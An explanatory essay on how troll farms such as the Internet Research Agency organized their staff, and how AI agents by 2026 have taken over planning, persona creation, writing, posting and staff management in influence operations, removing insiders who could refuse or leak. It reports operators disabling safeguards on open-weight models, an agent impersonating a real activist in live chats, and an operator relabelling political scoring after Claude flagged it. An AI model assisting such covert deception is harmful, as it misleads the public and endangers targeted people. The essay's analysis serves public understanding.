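# Replacing the Staff of Influence Operations with AI Agents, and the Checks That Go with Them

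## What influence operations are and how their staff can restrain them

In 2015 hundreds of people worked 12-hour shifts around the clock in a four-story building in St. Petersburg, flooding the internet with propaganda promoting Vladimir Putin's worldview, according to an Associated Press article in the Kyiv Post, *Russia steps up propaganda push with online Kremlin trolls*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, who in 2026 ran a program named "fake_news_3.py" that had Anthropic's AI model Claude write invented political news in fixed batches.

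Both were influence operations, which are organized attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. One definition, from *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), is "covert or deceptive efforts" to influence what a target audience thinks, whoever makes the effort and whether or not the message is true. An operation may try to persuade people, stir up those who already agree, or distract an audience from an awkward story. Many target foreigners, but many others are domestic. For example, a campaign supporting the Tanzanian government, which Twitter removed in 2021, used false copyright complaints against the accounts of Tanzanian activists. Between 2016 and early 2023, Meta and Twitter took down well over a hundred operations from dozens of countries, a count that excludes any that went undetected.

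An influence operation, unlike advertising or open state propaganda, conceals who is behind it. Its staff therefore have a secret they could reveal, such as that a supposed American activist is really an employee in St. Petersburg. Employees of an openly sponsored campaign have no great secret to reveal.

### The people and the tools

An influence operation's sponsor is the government, party or client that orders and pays for it. An operator is a person who runs accounts, writes or reviews content, or directs the AI that does so. Operators work through personas, which are invented identities behind fake accounts or bylines. A troll farm is an organization that pays staff to post through fake accounts.

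Sponsors and operators may have very little to do with each other. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages under the names of fake journalists. The sites' politics changed depending on who was paying, though Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were.

Influence operations first used language models as drafting aids. In a human-machine team, a model drafts the content and a person reviews it before posting. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An agentic pipeline links several agents and programs so that each stage of the operation feeds the next. A New York Times report from September 2026, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes campaigns from Iran,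 China and Israel in which hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on the big social platforms and filled them with political posts. US officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage. The campaigns were crude, but the Iranian campaign's accounts, which posed as ordinary residents of large American cities, had nearly 80,000 followers.

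Whether a developer can stop an influence operation depends on where the model runs. If the model is hosted on the developer's servers, the developer can see how customers use it and cut them off. Anthropic can therefore catch an operation while its operators are still planning it, though it can't track the content once they post it elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where the developer can't see how it is used. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the Times that no company can shut such a system down. In most of the campaigns in that report, the operators had also switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating fake accounts.

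### Rating how far an operation spreads

Researchers usually grade operations on a six-category scale that Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 Brookings paper. An analyst can assign a category from public evidence alone, without knowing what the sponsor hoped to achieve. Anthropic used the scale to rate most of the nine influence cases in its 2026 report, and rated none of those above Category Four.

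| Category | How far the content travels | A case that Anthropic placed there |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Batches of 50 posts made to look like grassroots opinion in Kenya |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | LKM Company's invented news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | About 300 fake influencer accounts and a front charity, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates |
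| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream media | Pro-Russian material broadcast daily by a radio station in the Central African Republic |
| Five | High-profile people such as celebrities or candidates amplify it | None |
| Six | It sets off a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | None |

The ratings need careful interpretation. In the Central African case, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, created and funded the radio station in 2017, so part of the "breakout" into mainstream media came from owning a station rather than winning over an independent editor. The scale also does not measure persuasion. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats it as an open question whether influence campaigns change public opinion at all, even as AI raises their quantity and quality.

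*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also argues that the scale works for campaigns that seek virality but fits poorly when wide exposure is not the goal. In one of Anthropic's own cases, for example, operators linked to an Iranian opposition movement cloned a real activist's Telegram account and had an AI agent hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know. The operators used the archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. The operation rates a Category Two, which reflects very little of the danger to those people.

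### Three ways staff can restrain a sponsor

A sponsor who needs hundreds of people depends on their cooperation. They can object to an order or refuse it, work slowly or badly, or tell outsiders. An insider is anyone who knows from the inside that the operation exists and is deceptive. A leak is the release of inside information by an insider, an infiltrator or a hacker. A whistleblower is an insider who knowingly reports wrongdoing to the press, the public or an authority.

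A staff member can deliberately restrain an influence operation only if they know what the work is for, object to it, and are able to do something about it. Each of these conditions fails quite often.

Sponsors can hide the nature of an operation from its staff, who then have nothing to object to. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian operation built around a front research center in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. But staff do not always stay ignorant. Operators affiliated with the Internet Research Agency, the St. Petersburg company, hired unsuspecting freelance journalists to write for proxy outlets. According to Goldstein and colleagues, the scheme failed when the journalists began to look more closely at the publications. AI tools can also reduce what each worker knows. Anthropic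 found operations coordinated through shared instruction files, so the people producing content never had to know one another.

Staff who know what they are working on do not always object to it. Some believe in the cause. A "content factory" run from the Iranian city of Mashhad used dozens of activists, under a state doctrine that treats propaganda as a religious duty. Others need the money. *Tale of a Troll* (Green, 2018) relates that Marat Mindiyarov took a job in the St. Petersburg building in December 2014 because he was unemployed, lived next door and was curious. After a short time he quit and began warning his friends. Lyudmila Savchuk already opposed the operation when she took a job there. She wanted to see how it worked and, she told The World (2019), to find out whether there was some way to stop it.

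Refusal, bad work and disclosure differ in what staff need to be able to restrain a sponsor. Refusal works only if the person is hard to replace or if many refuse together. If one writer quits a staff of hundreds, managers may only need to advertise the job. Still, some managers seem to worry about loyalty. The Russian-speaking actor behind the Central African radio operation had Claude draft staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", along with a three-strike dismissal process and a rubric for scoring employees' articles. Ordinary employers also discipline staff, so these documents don't prove that anyone at the station resisted, but the loyalty clause suggests that someone doubted the staff's loyalty.

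Staff can hurt an operation by accident, through careless work. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, ran a front news site about Syria whose invented journalists began to plagiarize each other. An editor at a publication that had received one of their articles noticed, asked about it, got a strange answer and started to investigate. Any large staff will do some careless work, so this can happen even if no one inside has a conscience.

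Disclosure needs the fewest people, because one person is enough if they have evidence, find someone who will listen, and are willing to break any promise of secrecy that came with the job. In DIIS's *My life as a troll*, Savchuk recalls that the woman who told her about the work described a secret project at a secret location for a secret organization that she was not allowed to talk about.

### Oversight that nobody designed

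Most discussions of how to restrain the powerful concern oversight designed for that purpose, such as lawyers who vet orders, auditors who trace spending, and courts and legislatures that can demand an explanation. The restraint that staff exert is undesigned. It exists only because the work needs people, and it has no particular aim. A worker who works slowly may be acting out of principle, boredom or loyalty to a rival faction, and the effect on the sponsor is much the same.

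Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole states. Leaders who can replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them no longer need human supporters. A summary of the work, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, observes that even dictators today depend on other people to stay in power, and that this dependence spreads power through society. The argument only partly carries over to influence operations, because a troll farm can usually replace a worker who refuses to take part, whereas an army that refuses can stop a coup outright. But even one troll farm worker can publish what they know about the operation.

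The loss of staff should therefore matter most where formal oversight is weakest. According to *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025), the United States also wants machine-learning technology for AI-generated propaganda campaigns overseas. Its courts, Congress and inspectors general would remain if it employed fewer human propagandists, although an inquiry would have fewer witnesses to call. A security service in an authoritarian state, or a private firm with a discreet client, may have had little to restrain it besides its own employees.

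Some AI developers are trying to build a substitute for staff restraint into their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants Claude to have, including a duty to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares such refusal to a person's: "Just as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". This is a designed form of oversight that depends on what the developer chose to train and on operators using a model that still has that training.

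The public record makes it hard to tell how strong this unplanned check was, or how much of it disappears with the jobs. The record includes the staff who blew the whistle but few of the colleagues who kept quiet, which can make the check look stronger than it was. It can also make the check look weaker, because a sponsor who drops a plan for fear that staff would refuse to carry it out or leak it leaves no trace.

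How much of this restraint disappears depends on which staff remain. Goldstein and colleagues expected in 2023 that language models would spare propagandists from hiring people who might put an operation at risk, and some of the newer cases fit. Anthropic describes operators using Claude for manuals, target databases and plans that would otherwise take "a staffed program office". In surveillance, a related field, it reports that a Chinese unit gathering intelligence on religious affairs shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. But the Iranian opposition network that cloned the activist's account kept a committee to approve content, and correctors who passed drafts up to managers. Any of these people could still refuse, do the job badly or call a reporter.

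## How staffed troll farms organize their work

The public knows more about the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St. Petersburg, than about any other troll farm. Former employees described it to reporters, one of them copied its documents, and American investigators later obtained its budgets. These accounts mostly match on how the work ran but differ, sometimes widely, on how many people did it.

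### Departments

The U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, describes a company with a management group and departments for finance, graphics, data analysis, information technology and search-engine optimization (getting pages to rank high in search results). Concord, a pair of catering and management companies controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Russian government contracts, funded the agency and recommended personnel. The agency's general director met Prigozhin regularly in 2015 and 2016. These are prosecutors' allegations, but they fit what former employees had already told the press.

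The writers had their own departments, split by platform and audience. *One Professional Russian Troll Tells All* (Volchek and Sindelar, 2015) is an interview with Marat Burkhard, who spent two months there. He listed departments for the blogging site LiveJournal, news, images and videos, as well as Ukrainian and English departments that bombarded sites such as CNN's and the BBC's with comments. The 20 people in his own department commented on the forums of Russian town websites.

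Lyudmila Savchuk told DIIS that commenters were at the bottom of the hierarchy and that whole teams only created fake profiles. She worked in a more select department called Special Projects. In *The Agency*, Adrian Chen's 2015 New York Times Magazine article, she describes writing blogs for three personas. One was a fortuneteller named Cantadora, who covered relationships, weight loss and feng shui, and sometimes predicted glory for Putin.

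The US desk, known for a time as the "translator project", existed by April 2014. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, its "specialists" worked day and night shifts to match American time zones, and received lists of American holidays so that their personas could post about them. Managers told them how many accounts to run and which ones should only promote the others. A former employee quoted in MEMRI's *Former Employee of Saint Petersburg Troll Factory* recalled a written guide called "Strategy" and a ban on mentioning Russia or Putin. He said the foreign department looked down on the Russian one as "bots and trolls".

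### Shifts, quotas and pay

Savchuk and Burkhard both worked 12-hour shifts, two days on and two days off. They received a list of topics each morning, and during the day they received "technical tasks", which set out the points to make about the latest news. Over two shifts, Savchuk had to produce five political posts, ten nonpolitical ones and 150 to 200 comments on her colleagues' posts, according to StopFake. Burkhard had to write 135 comments of at least 200 characters each per shift, or about one every five minutes.

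One troll worked in a team of three. One member played a "villain" who criticized the authorities, another replied with a picture, and the third replied with a link. They then moved to the next town's forum, covering 35 forums in a day. All three had to use the same five keywords without changing the grammatical endings, which is hard in Russian. Leaked work rules that Global Voices published in 2015 required each post to have keywords in the headline and text, a picture or video, and at least 700 characters on the day shift or 1,000 on the night shift. Posts that broke any of these rules didn't count toward the quota.

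The pay was high for such work. Burkhard got 45,000 rubles a month if he met his quota. Savchuk got 41,000, then about $777, which was as much as some tenured professors earned. Burkhard said staff who knew foreign languages got 65,000 or more, and that he was horrified to find managers getting 70,000 to 80,000 for reading what he wrote.

The lowest-ranked staff on the US desk earned 60,000 rubles, administrators up to 90,000 and managers 120,000, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Troll Factory's Methods and Figures Revealed*. Mother Jones' *Russian Journalists Just Published a Bombshell Investigation About a Kremlin-Linked "Troll Factory"* puts the lowest pay at 55,000, plus bonuses that depended on how the targeted communities reacted. Both articles summarize the same October 2017 investigation by RBC, a Russian business news outlet.

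Employees could earn bonuses, but they were also fined 500 rubles for arriving a minute late. Those Chen met had signed a nondisclosure agreement but had no official contract. Gizmodo's *What It's Like to Work For Putin's Internet Troll Army*, which summarizes a Guardian report, adds that employees were paid in cash and had to keep the job secret.

### How many people, and how much money

Published headcounts range from 250 to about a thousand. They come from the sources above; Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations*, another summary of RBC's findings; records cited in Meduza's *Translators, psychologists, and inventors* (2018); and Savchuk's interview in DW's *Russian troll farm insider opens up* (2018). The best evidence on money is an affidavit by FBI agent Holt (2018) in *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna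 Khusyaynova*, the criminal case against the operation's chief accountant.

| Source | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| StopFake, citing a Russian newspaper, 2015 | 400 | At least 20 million rubles a month (about $400,000) |
| Global Voices, 2015 | Over 400 | Not given |
| DW, from workers' accounts | About 1,000 | Not given |
| Meduza, from records | About 500 | About $1 million a month |
| Meduza, on RBC | 250 or more, with up to 90 on the US desk | Nearly $1 million a year in salaries for the whole agency |
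| Mother Jones, on RBC | 800 to 900 in mid-2015; later 80 to 90 on the US desk | About $1 million a year in salaries for the US desk alone |
| U.S. Department of Justice | "Hundreds", with more than 80 on the US desk by July 2016 | Over 73 million rubles a month (over $1.25 million) by September 2016, for all of Project Lakhta |
| Holt | "Hundreds", across a dozen companies | About $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017, for all of Project Lakhta |

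The sources nearly agree on the size of the US desk, which had 80 to 90 people at its peak in 2016 and about 50 by October 2017.

The totals are harder to reconcile. The two summaries of RBC can't both be right about the same group of people, because Meduza puts the US desk at up to a third of the staff and Mother Jones puts it at a tenth. Burkhard described about 40 rooms with some 20 people in each, or 800 people, which favors the larger total. The shifts also fit that total. Savchuk told DIIS that a few hundred people were always at work. Working two days on and two days off, day and night, takes four crews, so 200 people at work at any hour would mean about 800 on the payroll. Not every department need have kept those hours, but a count of people at their desks would still be much lower than a count from the payroll. The figure of 250 may leave out support staff or sister companies, though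 neither summary confirms this.

Most of the confusion about money comes from mistaking the budget of the whole program for that of its US operation. The 73 million rubles a month covered all of Project Lakhta, Concord's wider program, which also targeted Russia, Ukraine and the European Union and included several news agencies. Holt puts actual spending for 2016 at 720 million rubles, an average of 60 million a month. The Moscow Times puts the US desk's budget at 60 to 70 million rubles a year, less than a tenth of that total.

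Meduza also seems to have misread the salary figure. Even 250 people on $700 a month would cost $2.1 million a year, about twice the total in its summary for the whole agency. Ninety people on 60,000 rubles a month would cost 65 million rubles a year, or about $1 million, so the figure almost certainly covers only the US desk.

Most likely, the troll farm employed several hundred people, perhaps 800 or more at its height, and fewer than a hundred of them worked on the United States.

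### Managing people who do not believe in the work

A sponsor who pays hundreds of people to write things they may not believe can't easily see how hard they are trying or whether their work is effective. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Burkhard met some fanatics who kept ranting about politics over lunch, but he thought most of his colleagues just wanted the money and knew next to nothing about politics. He was pro-Western himself and kept quiet about it. Savchuk told DW that the workers were usually about 20 years old, and that some had come from other cities and had rent to pay.

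The IRA dealt with this by vetting and monitoring its staff. When Burkhard applied, he had to write a sample text on the pros and cons of vegetarianism, then one on humanitarian convoys in Donetsk, a city in eastern Ukraine held by Russian-backed separatists. Employees took an ideology test of 15 or 20 questions. Anyone who made a couple of mistakes had to retake it, and managers fired people they considered hopeless. Managers also read what employees posted. When Burkhard posted a caricature of Viktor Yanukovych, the ousted Ukrainian president whom the IRA treated favorably, they called him in at once to explain himself.

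According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2019 report, managers watched the offices by CCTV and were "obsessed with statistics" such as page views, posts and clicks. The committee took this from Chen's article, so its report is not independent confirmation of what Chen's interviewees said.

Counting posts is much easier than measuring whether they change minds, and the staff learned to meet their quotas. Savchuk told DIIS that employees almost never read the articles they commented on. They scrolled straight to the bottom and entered the comment they had been told to write. Burkhard thought that real people didn't use the forums, in which case the members of his three-person team were arguing only with each other. Most of Savchuk's quota consisted of comments on her own colleagues' posts. Twenty people who each met Burkhard's quota would produce 2,700 comments in a shift, and their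 managers could report that number to their superiors even if no outsider had read the comments.

Volchek and Sindelar found few other comments on the forums where the trio had posted, yet the topic rose to the top of Yandex, Russia's leading search engine. Posting enough keywords in enough places may push a topic up the search results even if the sentences around them are nonsense, so a quota that looks absurd to the person filling it can still serve one of the sponsor's aims.

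The US desk had better measures. Its managers tracked likes, comments, reposts and audience growth, and reviewed posts to make sure an American could plausibly have written them. Bonuses tied to readers' reactions are harder to earn with filler. But the managers counted posts too. In September 2016 an internal review criticized the specialist behind the Facebook group "Secured Borders" for having too few posts that attacked Hillary Clinton.

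The sponsor, Concord, wanted reports too, so about once a month the chief accountant sent it an itemized budget, with entries for Facebook advertising, "Activists" and garbage disposal. Concord disguised its payments as fees for software support, but the budgets listed the real expenses because Concord needed to know what it was paying for.

All this supervision produced records. The cache that contained the IRA's work rules also included a list of accounts, which showed that Natalya Drozdova, a blogger supposedly interested in art and psychology, was really an employee named Tatyana Kazakbayeva. A sponsor who trusted the staff could have kept fewer such records, and an insider would have had less to copy.

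### Officials who post as part of their job

The Chinese government avoids part of the hiring problem by using people who already work for it. Their nickname, the "50-cent party", comes from a rumor that they earn 50 Chinese cents, about $0.08, for each post.

King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, checked the rumor that government commenters are paid 50 cents a post. They used 2,341 emails, released by an anonymous blogger in December 2014, from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi Province. They extracted 43,757 posts from the emails and traced 99.3% to more than 200 government agencies, including the district's sports bureau, tax bureau and court. The propaganda office itself had written about a fifth of the posts. King and colleagues found no sign that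 anyone got 50 cents, or any extra pay, and guessed that posting was either a job requirement or helped in performance reviews.

These officials also had to show that they had done the work, so they emailed copies of their posts to the propaganda office for credit. That office reported to offices above it. The officials could work quickly. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the Zhanggong authorities circulated an email about the unrest at 5:30 p.m., and by 8:00 p.m. they were reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development.

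About 80% of the posts in the emails were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and praise for martyrs. Almost none argued with the government's critics, though most journalists and scholars had assumed that arguing was the whole job. One possibility was that officials did argue online but reported only their cheerful posts. To test this, King and colleagues found 498 of the accounts from the emails on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, and collected all 167,977 of their posts. Cheerleading fell to 51%, perhaps partly because some of the accounts were officials' personal ones, which covered more subjects. Argument made up only 6%, so selective reporting doesn't explain why it was so rare in the emails.

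King and colleagues estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year across China. If Zhanggong is typical, people wrote nearly all of them, and nearly all the writers knew that they were posting on orders while posing as ordinary citizens. China therefore had more insiders who could speak out than any troll farm could have, but an official who did so would risk their career to confirm what many people already believed. Chinese internet users already accused one another of belonging to the 50-cent party, and when an early version of the study came out, a state-owned newspaper responded with an editorial that King and colleagues read as a rare admission that the practice exists.

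### Contractors in tiers

In the Philippines, political campaigns have bought this work from the advertising industry. Ong and Cabañes (2018), in *Architects of Networked Disinformation*, describe a hierarchy with advertising and public relations strategists at the top, paid online influencers below them, and low-paid operators of fake accounts at the bottom. The strategists deal with the client and design the campaign. An account operator knows the persona is fake but can do the job without knowing the whole plan or what other teams are posting.

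Russia has contractors as well. Platon Mamatov told Chen that he ran a troll farm in the Ural Mountains from 2008 to 2013. Its 20 to 40 workers, mostly students and young mothers, carried out online tasks for Kremlin contacts and local officials of the ruling party. He said there were scores of similar outfits around the country.

Using a contractor puts some distance between the sponsor and the staff. Only the person who took the order needs to know the sponsor's name, so a leak by junior staff may expose the fake accounts without revealing who paid for them.

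### Staff who do not know whom they serve

In March 2020 Facebook and Twitter removed accounts belonging to a small operation in Ghana with links to the IRA. It presented itself as a nonprofit, and its staff posted about race and other divisive subjects in the United States. The staff apparently did not know who they were working for, although Facebook said that people in Ghana and Nigeria had taken part both wittingly and unwittingly.

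The IRA had already done something similar with Americans. Over two years it spent almost $80,000 on roughly 100 local activists, who staged about 40 rallies, according to Meduza. The IRA's staff dealt with them online in English, and the activists did not know that the money was Russian. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that one American built a cage on a flatbed truck for a rally in Florida and that another dressed as Clinton in a prison uniform. In May 2016, three days before Prigozhin turned 55, the IRA arranged for someone to stand in front of the White House with a sign reading "Happy 55th Birthday Dear Boss". It told the person only that the boss was a leader and "our funder".

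These people did the IRA's work, some for pay, but they were not insiders and could not have leaked the Russian connection. The chief accountant handled paperwork, but she could have exposed the companies, the bank accounts and the man who funded them. Headcount is therefore a poor guide to how many people could expose an operation or how much each could reveal.

| Form | Knew who was behind it | Knew at least that the posts were deceptive | Apparently knew neither |
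|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | Directors and the chief accountant | Commenters, bloggers and US desk specialists | About 100 American activists |
| Chinese government commentators | The officials who posted and the offices they reported to | The same officials | None known |
| Philippine campaigns | The strategists | Operators of fake accounts | None known |
| Ghana office | Whoever dealt with the Russians | Uncertain | At least some of the staff |

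Even inside the St. Petersburg building, some employees knew more about the operation than others. The handful Chen interviewed did not know the chief executive's name, and Savchuk said nobody clearly explained what the work was for. But Irina Kaverzina, a US desk specialist, understood what her work was for. In September 2017 she emailed a relative that the FBI had "busted our activity", and that Americans had believed her posts were "written by their people".

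Some of this unevenness looks deliberate. Burkhard said that employees stayed in their own rooms and that friendship between departments "isn't encouraged". Savchuk told DW that commenters got their tasks by word of mouth, which leaves nothing to copy, although she also described written instructions on the office computers. The IRA also seems to have become more selective in its hiring. Vitaly Bespalov, a journalist who had worked there, said in WGBH's *A mole among trolls* (2018) that every insider who had written about it had worked there in 2014 or 2015, and that "accidental types like me" could no longer get jobs there.

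None of this involved language models. Sponsors were already withholding information from staff because every employee who knew about the operation was a risk. A sponsor can easily hide who is paying, but it is much harder to hide the deception from the people who carry it out. Someone in St. Petersburg who has to pass for a Texan knows that it is a pretense. A sponsor can keep workers fully ignorant only if the task looks honest on its own, like writing an article, holding a sign or posting for a charity.

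These workers may not stay ignorant, either. One who looks into the employer, as the IRA's freelance journalists did, can quickly learn what insiders know without having agreed to keep it secret.

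## Which jobs AI agents have taken over

By 2026 language models were doing at least part of every major job in a troll farm, including the managers' jobs. Most of the evidence comes from the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and novel, so they aren't typical. The company could see what operators asked Claude to do, but much less of what people did elsewhere.

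The cases rarely show anyone losing a job. Anthropic often judges that a task would otherwise have needed a team, but it gives no headcounts from before the operators had AI. Some of these operations probably never had a staff to replace, because one person used a model to do work that would once have needed paid staff. Whether AI replaced employees or made hiring them unnecessary, fewer people are in a position to refuse the work, quit or talk to a reporter.

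### Planning the campaign

Advertising strategists planned the Philippine campaigns, and managers at the Internet Research Agency (IRA) handed out guides and daily topic lists. Three Iranian users gave much of this kind of work to Claude. They worked in or for the culture ministry's Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a state propaganda office in Mashhad, and a body called the Bina Cultural Observatory. Claude drafted campaign plans, doctrine manuals, systems of personas and schedules for amplifying posts. One set of documents carried the culture organization's official branding and described a nine-part program of influence abroad, and another contained plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral.

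Planners usually know who is sponsoring the campaign and what it is for. Replacing them with a model therefore removes better-informed insiders than replacing comment writers does, but far fewer people.

In another case, which Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), one person ran five lines of work at once by setting up Claude as a persona named "Deadshot". The UAE opposes the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and a doctrine file kept Claude to the single goal of breaking up the movement worldwide through hundreds of sessions. A human staff would have needed briefings and supervision to stay on message for that long. But the user supplied the doctrine ready-made, so Claude was carrying out a strategy more than devising one.

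In other operations, people did the planning themselves. The Kenyan operator had decided on the political messages before using Claude, and the Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic seems to have done most of the planning offline.

### Researching targets

Working out whom to address and what might persuade them used to require researchers who knew the language and had time to read thousands of posts. The exile network that cloned an activist's Telegram account, which Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, collected material from more than 500 social media channels. It sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history, and its psychological profiles drew on 51,944 archived messages. A person reading one message every ten seconds would need about 144 hours to read them all once.

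The UAE-linked operator used Claude to profile prominent journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament. The same person compiled dossiers on UN special rapporteurs, who are independent human rights experts, after they criticized the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

A model can also replace the programmers who build research tools. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. The company used Claude to build a system that combined census data with millions of voter records and profiled all 222 parliamentary constituencies, focusing on divisions over race, religion and royalty. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), a single consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to create a surveillance system that collects data from mobile operators and compiles dossiers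 on people. Programmers on such projects often learn what the system is for, so they are potential insiders too.

### Creating personas

At the Internet Research Agency (IRA), whole teams made fake profiles, and Lyudmila Savchuk kept three invented bloggers going by hand. LKM Company, the French agency behind the fake local news sites, gave each site its own account on X. More than 250 other accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, commented on the stories. The exile network made a talking avatar for each article promoting its leader's political program. The avatars spoke Persian and looked like ordinary Iranians.

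Imitating a real person takes more skill than inventing one, because people who know that person may notice mistakes. Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to copy his style before the exile network's agent began talking to his contacts. A human impersonator could have done the same, but would have needed fluent Persian, a talent for mimicry and a willingness to deceive the man's acquaintances one by one.

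Personas can also be institutions. The UAE-linked operator created a front charity that copied the identity of a real Swiss organization, and published reports under its name. The operator also borrowed the identity of a real Sudanese human rights group and had Claude write testimony for two named people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic treats the testimony as delivered in its overview of trends, but says in its account of the case that it could not confirm whether the testimony reached its audience. Either way, the plan needed two people who were willing to read the testimony out.

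### Writing and translating

Most of the staff in St. Petersburg were writers, and writing is the job that models have taken over most completely. The one-man operation in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce text in batches. Each batch had 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions, which the operator probably fed to another company's image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. The stories supported the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and were aimed at rural supporters who could not read well. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved.

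A troll farm would have needed several writers for the same work, and each would have known that the news was fake. In Bangladesh, the man who ran the operation is the only person known to have been aware of this.

Russian state media instead used Claude to get more work out of the people they already had. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. A contractor wrote pieces in Latin American Spanish, supervised by a presenter and producer from the Sputnik network. An employee of a state-owned outlet produced screen captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts, at least one of which went on air. Anthropic judged that work on this scale would normally take a team of trained editors.

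That estimate is hard to check because Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output passed through Claude. These were also working newsrooms with their own editors, and Sputnik is openly Russian. The covert part was passing claims from outlet to outlet to make them look independently confirmed. An editor could still have refused to run a story, but one compliant employee using a model could do more of the work that reluctant colleagues would once have shared.

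Models also remove much of the need for linguists. The IRA had paid extra for staff who knew foreign languages. The Iranian institutions used Claude to turn official intelligence bulletins into content in six languages, including Urdu, Malay and Spanish, and planned to expand to 20. LKM's system could rewrite one news story with opposite political slants for different countries.

In Kenya the model did less. The operator often came with topics and posts already drafted and had Claude polish them. The operator also used the same workflow to promote retail brands.

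### Posting and replying

Much of the posting in these cases did not need a language model. The Bangladeshi operator had a second, ordinary program that queued videos on YouTube a month or more ahead. LKM's sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other on September 11, 2025. Schedulers and scripts could do this long before 2022 if someone supplied the text.

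In a conversation, a reply has to fit what the other person has just written. IRA commenters avoided this by posting what they had been told to post, often without reading the article they were commenting on. The exile network's agent had to answer the activist's contacts live, and the network also sent a made-up breaking news headline to more than 30 of them at once. The agent kept long-term memory files, which let it keep producing content without a person directing each session.

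In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, a Chinese-aligned operator who spoke no Arabic spent several days trying to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. Claude drafted the messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. This was espionage rather than an influence operation, but Claude did the same interpreting job, and a human interpreter would have learned a great deal by doing it.

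Simpler commenting continues too. OpenAI found mass commenting in an AI-enabled Iranian operation that also planted articles under the names of false journalists.

### Measuring results and reporting to the boss

IRA managers tracked page views and clicks, and the chief accountant sent the sponsor a monthly itemized budget. The Istanbul company had Claude build dashboards that showed how many likes and views its roughly 1,000 fake accounts had produced for each politician. Someone asked for a million artificial views for Malaysia's prime minister. The dashboard recorded figures in the millions for another senior official, but Anthropic could not verify them.

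Such a dashboard automates a manager's counting without fixing its flaw. In St. Petersburg, employees met their quotas by commenting on one another's posts. Similarly, the number a client sees on the dashboard could rise because of activity by the contractor's own accounts.

Models also write internal reports. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their superiors. OpenAI found internal reporting in the Iranian operation too. The UAE-linked operator had Claude prepare official-looking briefings, several of them for senior officials. Using models for this work means an operation needs fewer clerks and analysts, but the reports also show that these operators still answered to someone.

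### Managing the remaining staff

The IRA paid managers to read employees' writing, test their political views and dismiss those they considered hopeless. The operator of the Central African radio campaign handed parts of this work to Claude. Claude wrote job descriptions and the loyalty contracts. The operator then scored employees' articles and had Claude recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and kept using it.

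Anthropic does not report whether anyone lost a job because of these recommendations, but in this case AI gave the sponsor more control over the staff without replacing them. Reading every article for signs of disloyalty takes a manager hours, and a tired manager misses things. If a model can do it in seconds, an employee who quietly waters down the propaganda is more likely to get caught, so the staff would have less room to resist even if the operation kept them all.

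### Campaigns in which agents handled every stage

The strongest public evidence of agents handling an operation from start to finish is in the New York Times report of September 18, 2026, on campaigns run with open-weight Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's article about the investigation adds that US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms.

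One of the firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. It ran about 1,000 fake accounts with agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Ahead of the Israeli elections, the accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

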